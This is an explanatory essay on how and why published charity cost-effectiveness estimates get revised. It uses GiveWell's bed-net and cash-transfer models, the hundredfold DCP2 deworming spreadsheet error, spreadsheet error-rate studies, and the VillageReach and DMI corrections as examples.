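# Downward revisions of charity cost-effectiveness estimates, and what they imply for AI safety estimates

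## What a cost-effectiveness estimate is and why it changes

A cost-effectiveness estimate measures how much good a sum of money does, such as the number of dollars it takes to save one life. Economists and charity evaluators produce these estimates for health programmes in poor countries, and donors use them to choose between options such as bed nets and vaccines. Many published estimates have later changed by large factors, often for the worse. Similar estimates now exist for work on AI safety, where there is usually no outcome to check them against. The revisions in global health are therefore relevant to how much anyone should trust the AI safety estimates.

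Much of that record comes from two sources. One is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has operated since 2007, recommends grants and publishes the models behind them. GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, according to a page it updated in November 2025 (GiveWell, 2021).

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (Jamison, Breman and colleagues, 2006) is a World Bank reference work that compares health interventions by cost per unit of health gained. GiveWell relied on the second edition, usually called DCP2, in its early years, until a check in 2011 revealed a roughly hundredfold error in the figure for deworming.

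### A small bed-net estimate

The arithmetic is easiest to see in an example with round, invented numbers. A charity hands out bed nets treated with insecticide, which protect sleepers from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Suppose that:

- a net costs $5 to buy and deliver;
- one net in four ends up over a child under five (the rest go unused or cover older people);
- a net lasts two years;
- without a net, 5 in every 1,000 of these children die of malaria each year;
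- sleeping under a net prevents half of those deaths.

A million dollars then buys 200,000 nets. They protect 50,000 young children for two years, which is 100,000 child-years. Without nets there would be 500 deaths in that time, and the nets prevent 250 of them, so a life costs $4,000. On one line:

5 ÷ (0.25 × 2 × 0.005 × 0.5) = 4,000

The calculation only multiplies and divides, so a tenfold error in any factor changes the result tenfold. If the analyst types 5% for the death rate where she meant 0.5%, the answer falls from $4,000 to $400. Small errors also compound. If each of the four numbers in the brackets is 30% too high, the true cost is about $11,400.

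GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) uses the same structure for its Uganda estimate. It costs $22.15 to get one more child under five sleeping under a net, the net works for two years, 0.64% of unprotected children die each year from malaria and associated causes, and nets cut those deaths by 51%. That comes to about $3,400 per death averted. Further adjustments raise the cost to about $5,000. The largest downward adjustment to cost-effectiveness, 32%, is for the chance that the money displaces what other funders would have spent on nets. The death rate is especially uncertain. GiveWell's staff give it a 25th–75th percentile range of 0.3% to 0.9%, and varying the rate across that range moves the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from 8 to 21 times GiveWell's benchmark (explained below).

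Guesses about what would have happened without a grant can affect its cost-effectiveness estimate as much as any fact about mosquitoes. In August 2026, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* described a $276 million grant for 92 million mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell thinks 46 million of those nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and it expects the grant to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 of grant money per death averted. Crediting the grant with all 92 million nets would roughly double the estimated deaths averted, even though nothing in the DRC would change.

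### The units

Cost per life saved is the simplest unit. "Saving a life" here means preventing a death, usually a young child's. The lives are statistical, which means nobody can identify the 250 children in the example.

Many programmes relieve illness but prevent few deaths. Health economists measure their effects in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. To count the years lost to illness, economists give each condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 count as two DALYs, and a death that comes forty years early counts as forty, unless the analyst discounts later years, as many do. The less a programme spends to avert each DALY, the more cost-effective it is. *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one older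 GiveWell figure as both $3,340 per life saved and about $100 per DALY averted, which implies about 33 DALYs per death. In a chapter of DCP2, Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles say such a ratio can be read as the price of a unit of health. They note that the World Bank's threshold for "highly cost-effective", $100 per year of life saved, is arbitrary.

To compare health with income, GiveWell uses a third unit, the multiple of the benchmark. It assigns one unit of value to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 116 units to averting the death of a child under five from malaria. These are value judgements, and donors may disagree with them. GiveWell now sets the benchmark at about 0.003 units of value per dollar, close to its older estimate for giving cash to poor people. The invented net charity produces 116 units for $4,000, or 0.029 per dollar, which is nearly ten times the benchmark.

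### Three meanings of "reliable"

Someone who calls an estimate reliable may mean that it is close to the truth, that the method behind it is free of bias, or only that such estimates correctly rank two options. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, while noise scatters in both directions.

Suppose an analyst estimates that charity A spends $1,000 per life saved and charity B spends $3,000, when the true costs are $4,000 and $12,000. Both estimates are too low by a factor of four. A donor choosing between A and B still chooses correctly, because the shared error cancels when she compares them.

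The problem arises when she compares A with charity C, which a more careful analyst elsewhere has correctly estimated at $2,000 per life. She gives to A because she believes it is twice as good as C, when it is actually half as good. So a set of estimates can rank its own charities correctly and still be useless for comparing them with charities from another set.

Freedom from bias does not guarantee a right choice either. Suppose the estimate for charity D is $2,000 against a true $4,000, and the estimate for charity E is $6,000 against a true $3,000. One error halves the cost and the other doubles it, so there is no lean overall, but the donor picks the worse charity. (Picking the best-looking figure out of many noisy ones also tends to pick an overestimate, even if no single estimate leans.)

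GiveWell claims rather little for its numbers in the first of these senses. It calls them "extremely rough" and says it publishes them partly so that people can compare grants. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), researcher Alex Cohen described the estimates it makes at the time of a grant as "pretty noisy". But GiveWell also uses its estimates to decide whether a programme clears a fixed bar, six times the benchmark as of May 2026, and that requires more than a correct ranking. An error that inflated the estimates for all health programmes equally would leave their order unchanged but still lift weak ones over the bar.

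### Why a published figure changes

The revision factor is the later estimate of good done per dollar divided by the earlier one, so a factor below 1 means the programme now looks worse. Cost per life saved is the inverse of lives saved per dollar, so a rise from $4,000 to $8,000 is a revision factor of 0.5, and a fall from $4,000 to $2,000 is a factor of 2. Because successive factors multiply, we average them with the geometric mean. A halving and a doubling then average to 1, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 1.25 and would wrongly suggest improvement.

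There are five ways for a figure to move.

- Someone corrects a mistake. GiveWell (2023) found that one adjustment sat in the wrong part of its net model, where it trimmed too little. Moving it cut the estimates for two malaria charities by 1% to 16%.
- Better evidence arrives. GiveWell had assumed the same starting vaccination rate in every Nigerian state when it modelled New Incentives, a charity that pays small sums to carers who bring infants for vaccination. Surveys showed wide differences. State-by-state figures cut the estimate by 13% to 91% everywhere except Sokoto, where it rose by 46%.
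- Someone adds a factor that the estimate left out. The philosopher Peter Singer, in a passage that GiveWell (2017) reprints, discusses the campaign Nothing But Nets, which told donors that a $10 net saves a life. Most children who get a net would have lived without it. The economist Jeffrey Sachs allowed for this: he reckoned on one life a year for every hundred nets, over five years of use, which makes $200 per life. Even that, Singer points out, leaves out the nets that nobody sleeps under.
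- The world changes. New Incentives' cost per infant fell from $24.85 to $21.27, which raised its estimated cost-effectiveness by 14% to 17%.
- The yardstick changes, because the evaluator puts a new value on some outcome or measures against a new benchmark.

A revision counts against the original estimate only if it corrects a mistake, uses better evidence or adds a missing factor. In those cases, a perfectly informed analyst would have written down a different number on the day of publication, though nobody need be at fault. If the price of a net later rises from $5 to $10, the old figure of $4,000 is no less accurate for its own year. Adopting a new yardstick also doesn't count against the original estimate, because it changes the units without changing any belief about what nets do.

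This matters when people use revisions to measure how wrong estimates tend to be. Suppose the invented charity's cost per life rises from $4,000 to $16,000 over ten years. The cost doubled once because nets doubled in price, and again because a survey found that one net in eight, rather than one in four, covers a young child. The revision factor is 0.25, but only the survey corrected an error in the original estimate. That error was a factor of two, so treating 0.25 as the error overstates it twofold.

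Revisions are harder to sort in practice. New data showing a lower death rate may mean that the old rate was wrong or that fewer children now die, and often nobody can tell which. GiveWell's models are also meant to predict what a grant will do over the coming years. If prices change during those years, the prediction was wrong, and it seems fair to count at least the foreseeable part of the change as an error in the estimate.

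### When the yardstick is in question: cash transfers

GiveDirectly is a charity that gives money to poor households without conditions. For years GiveWell used its programme as a benchmark, with a value set at 1. Then GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) concluded that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as GiveWell had thought. GiveDirectly was still running the same programme, a single transfer of about $1,000 to each household by mobile phone, but GiveWell had not formally reviewed the evidence since 2019.

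The estimate rose in steps, which GiveWell lists by country as multiples of the old figure:

| After each update | Kenya | Malawi | Mozambique | Rwanda | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gains to neighbours who got no cash | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Fewer child deaths | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| New figures for how poor recipients are | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
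| Slower fading of the gains | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Other benefits and downsides | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The gain to neighbours is the largest single step in every country. Recipients spend their money locally, and the shopkeepers and millers who earn it spend it again. A trial by Egger and colleagues, which gave cash to 10,500 households in western Kenya, found that each dollar produced about $2.50 of economic activity and hardly changed prices. Taken at face value, the trial implies that neighbours gained about 180% as much as recipients did, according to GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024). Four other studies of GiveDirectly's work had found no such gains or slightly negative ones, and GiveWell settled on 60% to 70%. GiveWell also halved a preliminary finding that the cash cut deaths among under-fives by 46%, partly because the mechanism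 was unclear. Such large judgement calls make the new figure uncertain too, and GiveWell's middle range for Rwanda runs from 2.0 to 4.1.

The revision factor for cash itself is between about 3 and 4, meaning the old estimate was far too low. For every other charity on GiveWell's list, the revision affects only the benchmark used for comparison. A net programme rated at ten times the old value of cash would be rated at about three times the new value, though it averts as many deaths per dollar as before. Someone comparing the two editions would see a revision factor of 0.3 even though the evidence on nets had not worsened.

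GiveWell avoided that jump. It kept the old value at first, then in November 2025 it stopped basing the benchmark on GiveDirectly and redefined it as the value per dollar of doubling the consumption of a person living on $2.15 a day. GiveWell says the new value is close to the old one, so multiples from before and after the change remain comparable. GiveDirectly's programme is now three to four times as cost-effective as the benchmark.

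The comparison between nets and cash did change, though. A donor who had believed that nets do ten times as much good as cash now has reason to believe they do closer to three times as much. Part of this change may be an artefact, because GiveWell added the gains to neighbours for cash before it had settled whether health programmes that raise incomes produce them too. Replying to a reader, Chandler Brotak of GiveWell expected these gains to be smaller for health programmes, because cash reaches whole villages at once while the income gains from health programmes are small and scattered. Even if that intuition is wrong, adding neighbours' gains at the rate GiveWell uses for cash would raise the estimate for nets by only about a fifth, since higher income in later life makes up about 32% of the main modelled benefits of nets in Uganda.

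## The hundredfold error in the deworming figure

Deworming means giving people pills that kill parasitic worms. The pills cost a few cents each, so governments and charities often treat every child in a school without testing first. DCP2 put the cost of treating soil-transmitted worms (roundworm, whipworm and hookworm) at $3.41 per DALY averted. Only hygiene promotion was more cost-effective in the report. On DCP2's figures, a dollar spent on deworming bought as much health as $34 spent on family planning, or more than $90 spent on treating drug-resistant tuberculosis.

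In September 2011, GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* traced the figure to a spreadsheet with five mistakes. With these corrected, the same calculation gives $326.43. The revision factor is about 1/96, and none of the revision came from new evidence or a change in the world.

The calculation assumed a cost of 22.5 cents per child. At $3.41 per DALY, each treatment would give a child the equivalent of 24 extra days of healthy life, but at $326.43 it gives about six hours.

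### How GiveWell got the spreadsheet

DCP2 published the result without the calculation behind it. GiveWell wanted to examine one of the report's estimates in detail. It chose this one partly because the figure looked too good, since another study had estimated $280 per DALY for the same worms, and partly because it was considering whether to recommend the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a charity that supports deworming programmes.

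The work took months and involved six scholars. Peter Hotez, the lead author of DCP2's chapter on worms, sent some papers and referred GiveWell to a colleague, who referred it to two more. Unsure whether the correspondence would lead anywhere, GiveWell asked a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, to make his own estimate from the references the scholars had recommended. His cost per DALY was well above the published one, which was strange because he was using the chapter authors' own sources.

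The scholars then sent the spreadsheet, along with a badly labelled table of infection numbers used in it. The people involved in the calculation seemed to disagree about what the table's numbers meant. GiveWell found a co-author of the unpublished paper that the table came from, and she confirmed that the spreadsheet was based on a misreading of it. Before publishing, GiveWell sent a draft to the people who had made the estimate, and they confirmed the major errors.

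### One symptom of one worm

Nearly all the health gain in the spreadsheet came from curing one symptom, the impaired mental development that roundworm causes in some children. For Latin America, the inputs implied that about 22% of children aged 5 to 14 had this impairment, that it was about half as bad as being dead, and that one pill removed it completely for a year.

GiveWell checked this with simple multiplication and a published table of official statistics on the burden of disease. Latin America had about 110 million children in that age group. If 22% of them each lost 0.463 of a healthy year, the region would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year to this one symptom. The official figure was 31,000 for all roundworm symptoms in those children, and 915,000 for everyone in the world.

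Three mistakes had inflated the benefit of curing this symptom:

- The spreadsheet's author counted children at risk as children affected. In the table, 4,506 of every 100,000 Latin American children are at risk of the impairment, but only about 5% of those have it in any given year. This overstated the number of cases 20 times.
- The author then applied cases per million children to far fewer than a million children. Scaling up 4,506 per 100,000 gives 45,060 per million. The spreadsheet had 45,060 cases among only 208,530 children, which is how many 5- to 14-year-olds there are in a million people of all ages. This overstated the cases another 4.8 times.
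- The disability weight was wrong. The impairment should have a weight of 0.024, the same as anaemia. The weight in the spreadsheet, 0.463, belongs to a different symptom of roundworm, in which a mass of worms blocks the intestines. This overstated the severity 19 times.

The spreadsheet's author copied that last number correctly from the official list of disability weights, but the list had swapped the two symptoms, an error that went back to the 1996 edition. Colin Mathers, one of the list's authors, told GiveWell that he and his colleagues had corrected the error in the World Health Organization's spreadsheets, but that some published tables might still contain it.

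For the 208,530 Latin American children, the correction to this symptom looks like this:

| | In the spreadsheet | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children with the impairment | 21.6% | 0.225% |
| Children with the impairment | 45,060 | 470 |
| Disability weight | 0.463 | 0.024 |
| DALYs averted by curing it for a year | 20,900 | 11 |

The corrections reduce the estimated benefit from treating this symptom by a factor of about 1,850 (20 × 4.8 × 19.3). The corrected inputs also pass the check that the old ones failed. If 0.225% of 110 million children have a condition with a disability weight of 0.024, the region loses about 6,000 DALYs a year to it, which is below the official figure of 31,000.

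The total fell by much less than a factor of 1,850 because it is a sum over many symptoms. Suppose the original spreadsheet showed 100 units of health from deworming, 97 from this one symptom and 3 from all the others. This split is invented, but it roughly reproduces the real result. Dividing the 97 by 1,850 leaves 0.05 units. The mistake about cases per million affected every symptom of all three worms, so the other 3 units shrink about fivefold, to 0.6. The new total is 0.65, 153 times smaller than the original, and almost all of it comes from symptoms that contributed little before. In the real spreadsheet, correcting these three mistakes raised the cost from $3.41 to $515, a factor of 151.

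The remaining two mistakes concerned whipworm, and fixing them brought the cost back down to $326.43. The author had entered a duration of 0.05 years for severe dysentery when the source gave twelve months. The author had also swapped two disability weights, which made dysentery look milder than it is and mental impairment look worse. In the original spreadsheet, which greatly overstated the number of impaired children, the swap made whipworm look nearly four times as harmful as it should have. Once that number was corrected, the same swap made deworming look less cost-effective than it is. Whether an error raises or lowers an estimate can therefore depend on which other errors are still in the model.

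### What deworming costs after the corrections

GiveWell thought that $326.43 was too high. DCP2's method counts only one year of benefit, but some children develop lifelong impairments, and a child whose death is prevented gains more than one year of life. Including these longer effects lowers the cost to $138.28. GiveWell accepted that the omission of lifelong impairment was probably deliberate, but thought that counting only one year for a prevented death was arguably another error.

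Sinick (2011), in *Cost-Effectiveness in $/DALY for Deworming Interventions*, estimated a still lower figure of $82.54, assuming that treatment costs 8.5 cents per child. That lower cost alone would reduce $138 to about $52, so his other inputs must have been less favourable to deworming than those in the corrected spreadsheet.

DCP2 contained a separate error about schistosomiasis, a worm disease that people catch from infested fresh water. Its chapter on worms listed the cost of treatment as $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY. The correct range, $336 to $692, appears elsewhere in the same volume, and GiveWell had learnt of the misplaced decimal point a year before it got the spreadsheet. The misprint happened to nearly match the faulty $3.41, so neither number would have looked odd beside the other.

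Sinick's own range for schistosomiasis was $28 to $70. Following more recent research, he used a disability weight of 0.02 to 0.05, where DCP2 had used 0.005 to 0.006. GiveWell's best estimate for deworming overall was $30 to $80 per DALY.

"A factor of 100" describes the mistakes in the calculation and overstates how far GiveWell's view of deworming ended up from the published one. Going from $3.41 to between $30 and $80 is a factor of 9 to 23. The gap is smaller still for treating both kinds of worm together, as SCI did, because DCP2 had greatly overstated the cost-effectiveness of treating soil-transmitted worms but, on Sinick's reading of the research, had understated it for schistosomiasis. DCP2 gave $8 to $19 for the combination, and Sinick's estimates ran from $29 to $72, about four times as much.

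When GiveWell first emailed the spreadsheet's author, it had found only four of the five errors and had made substantial mistakes of its own about long-term effects. David Barry, a GiveWell supporter, rechecked the files in 2013. *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness* reports another error in the DCP2 spreadsheet, on the schistosomiasis sheet, though it was much less serious than the earlier ones. Barry also found a faulty formula in GiveWell's own deworming spreadsheet, which badly distorted some intermediate numbers but changed the final estimate by only about 10%.

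Barry worried more about the inputs than the formulas. More than half of the DALYs in GiveWell's version came from preventing lifelong impairment, at the standard disability weight of 0.024. As far as he could tell, researchers had settled on that number because the disability is small and 0.024 is a small number. He said he could easily be persuaded that his own estimates were wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

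Specialists, including several at the World Health Organization, have since accepted the correction. *Are current preventive chemotherapy strategies for controlling and eliminating neglected tropical diseases cost-effective?*, a 2021 review by Turner, Stolk and colleagues, lists DCP2's figure as $326.43 per DALY and notes the errors behind the published $3.41. The corrected figure is within the range of the review's other estimates. The $280 that had made GiveWell suspicious comes from Miguel and Kremer's study of a school programme in Kenya. A 2016 model by Lo and colleagues gives $174 where 85% of schoolchildren have worms and $1,077 where 20% do. A single worldwide figure for deworming would therefore be misleading even if every formula were correct.

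### Who had relied on $3.41

The Gates Foundation gave $3.5 million towards DCP2 and another $4.4 million to publicise its findings. The chapter on worms had 18 authors, many of them leading experts. According to GiveWell, an article in *The Lancet*, a consortium against child hunger called REACH, and Hotez himself, in an editorial, were among those citing DCP2's deworming estimates. Charity evaluators, including Giving What We Can, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy and GiveWell, had also used the estimates.

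*Helminth Infections* (Hotez, Bundy, Beegle and colleagues, 2006) also calls regular deworming the most cost-effective way to reduce illness from worms. The project behind DCP2 repeated this claim in a brief for wider readers, DCPP (2008), citing the low cost of treatment. The claim could be true whether deworming costs $3 or $300 per DALY, because it compares deworming only with other ways of fighting worms. Few such comparisons were available, since the chapter acknowledges that nobody had estimated the cost-effectiveness of sanitation or health education for this purpose.

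The error also changed how deworming ranked against other health programmes. At $326 per DALY, deworming is about as cost-effective as treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, and at $138 it is close to family planning. Vaccination and bed nets are both much more cost-effective. Even someone who used DCP2 only to rank programmes would therefore have ranked deworming too high.

The third edition, published in 2017, again contains a figure of about three dollars. In *An Investment Case for Ending Neglected Tropical Diseases*, Fitzpatrick, Nwankwo and colleagues write that interventions are available "for as little as US$3 per DALY averted". This is the low end for a whole group of diseases, and it need not mean that the old mistake survived. Turner and colleagues list estimates of $3 to $15 for river blindness, excluding the value of donated drugs. The third edition also has a chapter on deworming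 alone, *Economics of Mass Deworming Programs*, in which Ahuja, Baird and colleagues argue from expected costs and benefits. By then the debate had largely moved from DALYs to whether dewormed children earn more as adults.

### The argument over the other estimates

GiveWell concluded that it should hesitate to put any weight on a DCP2 figure that it could not fully check. It argued that any worm expert who independently examined the estimate would have caught the errors, so probably none had. If DCP2 had published its second-best result without such a check, its other results were suspect too.

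Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied in the comments that this went too far. GiveWell had examined one chapter by one group of authors, and other groups might have been more careful. Before the post, he might have put the chance that another highly rated DCP2 estimate would turn out to be wrong through simple computational errors at 3% for a factor of 100 and 10% for a factor of 10. After it, he put those chances at 10% and 30%. He would still use the estimates, but would first make every reasonable effort to obtain or reproduce the calculations.

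Alexander Berger, then at GiveWell, answered that these numbers amounted to "a vote of extremely low confidence". About 69% of all DCP2 estimates lie within a factor of 10 of the average, and more than 97% lie within a factor of 100. If every intervention in the report were equally cost-effective, and 70% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the truth, as Beckstead's probabilities allow, errors alone would produce a list much like the current one. A donor choosing from the top of that list would then be choosing the interventions whose cost-effectiveness had been most overestimated.

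This clever reply proves less than it seems to. Beckstead was talking about highly rated interventions, where large overestimates are most likely to end up, but Berger applied Beckstead's probabilities to the whole list. More importantly, "70% are not wrong by a factor of 10" could mean that 70% are exactly right and the rest are badly wrong, in which case most of the differences on the list would be real. Beckstead's numbers are compatible with both a worthless ranking and a fairly good one, and we can't tell which it is from one corrected spreadsheet.

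GiveWell picked the deworming figure partly because it looked wrong, which weakens the inference further. We can learn little from it about how often a randomly chosen DCP2 estimate is wrong. Berger's best evidence for the inference was that, as far as he could tell, the people who made the deworming estimate had also written DCP2's chapter on cost-effectiveness and worked on many of the others.

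The philosopher Will Crouch, now known as William MacAskill, accepted the verdict on DCP2 but warned against concluding that cost-effectiveness estimates in general are unreliable because one source is. He argued that donors still need to know how much good their money does, and that if a few months of checking can find an error this large, the world should pay for more such research. He also asked whether GiveWell had looked as hard for mistakes that made deworming look bad. Errors in both directions might remain in DCP2, and a critic who looks only for those that favor deworming will miss the others.

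Berger denied that GiveWell had set out to debunk anything. In 2008 GiveWell had praised DCP2 for its thoroughness, and it was hoping to recommend a deworming charity. The errors it reported also didn't all favour deworming, since fixing the last two made deworming look better. This seems a fair defence of how GiveWell treated this spreadsheet, but it doesn't quite address the worry that estimates are more likely to be checked when they look good. If DCP2 had wrongly given some excellent programme a cost of $300 per DALY, the programme would have been in the middle of the list and nobody would have asked for the file.

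Besides the mistakes, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticized the calculation for using average infection rates for whole regions, ignoring the drugs' side effects, and making no allowance for its key inputs coming from a few small studies. He called it basically a back-of-the-envelope figure and leaned towards giving such estimates no role in choosing charities.

In practice, GiveWell has ended up closer to MacAskill's position. In 2011 it said explicit estimates would continue to play a relatively small part in its choice between top charities, but it now holds programmes to a numerical bar. The first sign that something was wrong with the published estimate also came from a cost-effectiveness estimate, Sinick's.

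### How often spreadsheets contain errors

Studies of other spreadsheets give some idea of how many errors to expect in an unchecked model. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) collects inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, most of them by commercial auditors who spent several days on each. The inspections found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. In 14 laboratory studies where 967 people built spreadsheets for set tasks, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong.

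A small error rate per cell adds up quickly. If each cell independently has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of resting on at least one error (1 − 0.961²⁵). With 100 cells, the chance is 98%. Even if the error rate were a tenth as high, the chance with 100 cells would still be about a third.

Panko reports nine experiments in which people looking for errors in spreadsheets found 60% of them on average. At that rate, someone who finds five errors has probably missed about three, so it is unsurprising that Barry found another in a file that GiveWell had already corrected. Missing components are especially hard to spot because no cell contains a mistake.

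Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) point out in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* that the often-quoted error rate of 5% of formulas rests on only five studies, some of them quite informal, covering 43 spreadsheets. These rates also don't measure how large the errors are, since a wrong label and a misplaced decimal point may each count as one error.

Economic models of new medicines are closer to DCP2's estimates. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether medicines are worth their price. The manufacturer submits a model, and an independent group reviews it. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin et al., 2020) covers all 41 such appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Reviewers had reported errors in all but two of the models. Nineteen had one to four errors, sixteen had five to nine, and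 four had more. Every model had been through some form of validation before submission.

Few of these errors seem to have changed NICE's decision. In eight of the 41 appraisals, an error was notable enough to appear in NICE's final document, and NICE recommended the medicine in all eight. An earlier study, *Technical errors in cost-effectiveness models* (Trueman and Livings, 2013), counted only errors that came up at NICE's committee and found them in 39 of 102 appraisals. Trueman and Livings could rarely tell how much an error had mattered, because companies usually changed other parts of the model when they fixed it. So the best available base rate is for how often models contain mistakes, and there is no good one for mistakes that change an estimate by a factor of 10, which is what Beckstead and Berger were arguing about.

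NICE also has a reviewer open the file before anyone acts on the result, a step that DCP2's deworming estimate apparently lacked. According to *Lack of Face Validity in Health Technology Assessments* (2024), a review of past NICE assessments, nearly all the errors it covered were avoidable through teamwork, a quality check or comparison with other assessments. Comparing the deworming inputs with the official burden of disease would have been enough to prevent the $3.41 estimate.

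Typing and formula errors can raise or lower an estimate, but modelling choices may tend to push it in one direction. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers models that drug companies submitted in Canada. For 50 uses of cancer drugs, the reviewers thought the company had counted benefits over too long a period, and they shortened the period for 49 of them. Every formula in such a model can be correct. The company has made a series of defensible choices that happen to favour its product, and a search for spreadsheet errors would not reveal them.

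### A smaller correction: Development Media International

GiveWell has also published mistakes in its own models, including a smaller one from 2015 in its review of Development Media International. The charity broadcasts radio dramas that encourage parents to seek treatment for sick children. GiveWell's *Corrections in our review of Development Media International* reports that the estimated cost per life saved rose from $5,236 to $7,264, a revision factor of 0.72.

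The whole change came from correcting one false assumption about the campaign. An ongoing trial had found that more families were completing courses of malaria treatment in areas where DMI broadcast, although the difference was not statistically significant. GiveWell gave DMI credit for this because it assumed that the dramas included advice to finish the course, but DMI later clarified that they did not.

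GiveWell found other mistakes in the same model. In one case, an analyst had entered the upper bound of 18,724 malaria deaths among young children in Cameroon instead of the best estimate of 9,214. Doubling that input lowered the cost per life by only 11%, because malaria was one of several diseases counted. Once GiveWell stopped crediting DMI for completed malaria treatment, the mistake no longer affected the headline figure. In the deworming spreadsheet, by contrast, the worst errors affected the one symptom that supplied nearly all the benefit.

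A separate comparison for Burkina Faso mistakenly used data from Cameroon, which more than doubled the estimated cost per life in Burkina Faso. GiveWell normally has a second analyst check a page before publication, but it skipped that step to meet a deadline. It found the errors the following year, when staff rechecked its models.

GiveWell did not change its overall view of DMI, because it considered the correction small compared with its other doubts. Using its model, GiveWell predicted that the campaign would cut child deaths by 3.2%, while DMI, which was running the trial, predicted 10% to 20%. Those predictions differed by a factor of three to six, much more than the correction's factor of 1.4.

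## The rising cost of saving a life in GiveWell's estimates

GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through its best charity has changed many times since 2009, and in the early years it only rose. Jonah Sinick, who had rechecked the deworming estimate as a volunteer, later became a GiveWell analyst. In 2013, after leaving, he wrote that GiveWell had consistently revised its cost per life saved upwards, and that the latest figure was about ten times the first. He had once expected closer inspection to make charities look better about as often as worse.

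The first figure in his series comes from VillageReach, which GiveWell rated as its top charity from 2009 until November 2011.

### The $545 estimate

VillageReach improves the supply of vaccines and medicines to rural clinics. From 2002 to 2007 it ran a pilot project in Cabo Delgado, a province in northern Mozambique. Before the pilot, clinic workers had to travel to a warehouse to fetch vaccines, and clinics often ran out. VillageReach delivered vaccines to the clinics by truck each month, and supplied refrigerators and gas.

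By VillageReach's own account, it cost $5.76 to give a child the basic vaccines, including what the government spent. DCP2 put the usual cost in sub-Saharan Africa at $14.21 per child, equivalent to about $200 per death averted. GiveWell inferred that VillageReach's cost per death averted must be well under $200. (Scaling down in proportion gives about $80.)

Many of those children would have got their vaccines anyway, so GiveWell also made what it called a conservative estimate, of the cost per *additional* child:

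- VillageReach spent $3.91 million between 2001 and 2006.
- Vaccination rates rose faster in Cabo Delgado than in Niassa, a neighbouring province where VillageReach did not work. GiveWell credited VillageReach with the whole gap between the two in every year from 2003 to 2008. In 2007, for example, the rates were 95% and 67%, which made 20,939 additional children.
- Over the six years this came to 95,610 children, at $41 each.
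- If $15 per child corresponds to $200 per death averted, as DCP2 implied, then $41 per child corresponds to $545.

An earlier estimate, in GiveWell's July 2009 review, was $460. GiveWell then added what VillageReach had spent on a second project, in Nampula province, but counted no benefit from it. Including government costs would have raised the $545 estimate to $745. GiveWell calculated $1,150 for VillageReach's future work, which had a much larger budget, but expected the true cost to be under $1,000 because it had made so many cautious assumptions.

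GiveWell treated the gap between the provinces less cautiously. It believed that the provinces had started out level, but the gap was already 14 percentage points in 2003, when VillageReach was working in at most seven of Cabo Delgado's 17 districts. If the provinces hadn't started out level, and we count only the widening of the gap after 2003, the same arithmetic gives about 34,000 additional children and roughly $1,500 per death averted.

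### Whether VillageReach caused the rise

In 2009, GiveWell found no single piece of evidence for VillageReach's pilot project compelling, but the combination persuaded it: clinics had documented supply problems, shortages fell to almost nothing, vaccination rates rose from average to very high, and other charities were reportedly doing little on vaccination there. GiveWell re-examined the case in *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012), by which time VillageReach had received over $2 million on GiveWell's recommendation.

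The data on shortages were incomplete. VillageReach's staff usually recorded stocks when they delivered vaccines, so there was no record for clinics they failed to reach, which seem more likely to have run out. In 2006, the year of near-zero shortages, nearly half the months had a lot of missing data. VillageReach replied that vaccines usually got through within days, once the road was passable. Recorded shortages also didn't jump after gaps in the data, and GiveWell (2012) thought the chart had held up fairly well.

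Niassa was the bigger problem, because a newer survey found that vaccination had risen there by more than GiveWell had thought, without VillageReach. Rates in most other provinces stayed flat, according to GiveWell (2012), which is evidence against a nationwide cause, though the two northern provinces could have shared one. One candidate was a pool of foreign aid that Mozambique's health ministry could spend as it chose. Staff at USAID, the American aid agency, at first recalled that both provinces had spent an unusual share of it on vaccination. USAID later told GiveWell that the provinces had been able to do so, but that it didn't know whether they had. Vaccination may also have risen for different reasons in each province, since the World Bank and Irish Aid were supporting it in Niassa.

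By then GiveWell had seen this problem elsewhere and called it the "government interest confounder". A government starts to care about a health problem, a charity arrives at about the same time, and the numbers improve, though the charity may have contributed little. Niassa's rise was visible in the chart GiveWell had used in 2009, but GiveWell had no record of asking VillageReach about it. When a donor, Ian Turner, asked that year, VillageReach told him that Mozambique was still recovering from civil war and floods.

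If VillageReach's deliveries had raised vaccination rates, those rates should have fallen after it left in 2007. Its own survey found that 89% of one-year-olds were fully vaccinated in 2010, compared with 88% in 2008. But Cabo Delgado had meanwhile gained 20 health centres and a new combined vaccine, either of which could have masked a decline. A national survey in 2011 found a substantial fall in Cabo Delgado, while rates rose in Niassa.

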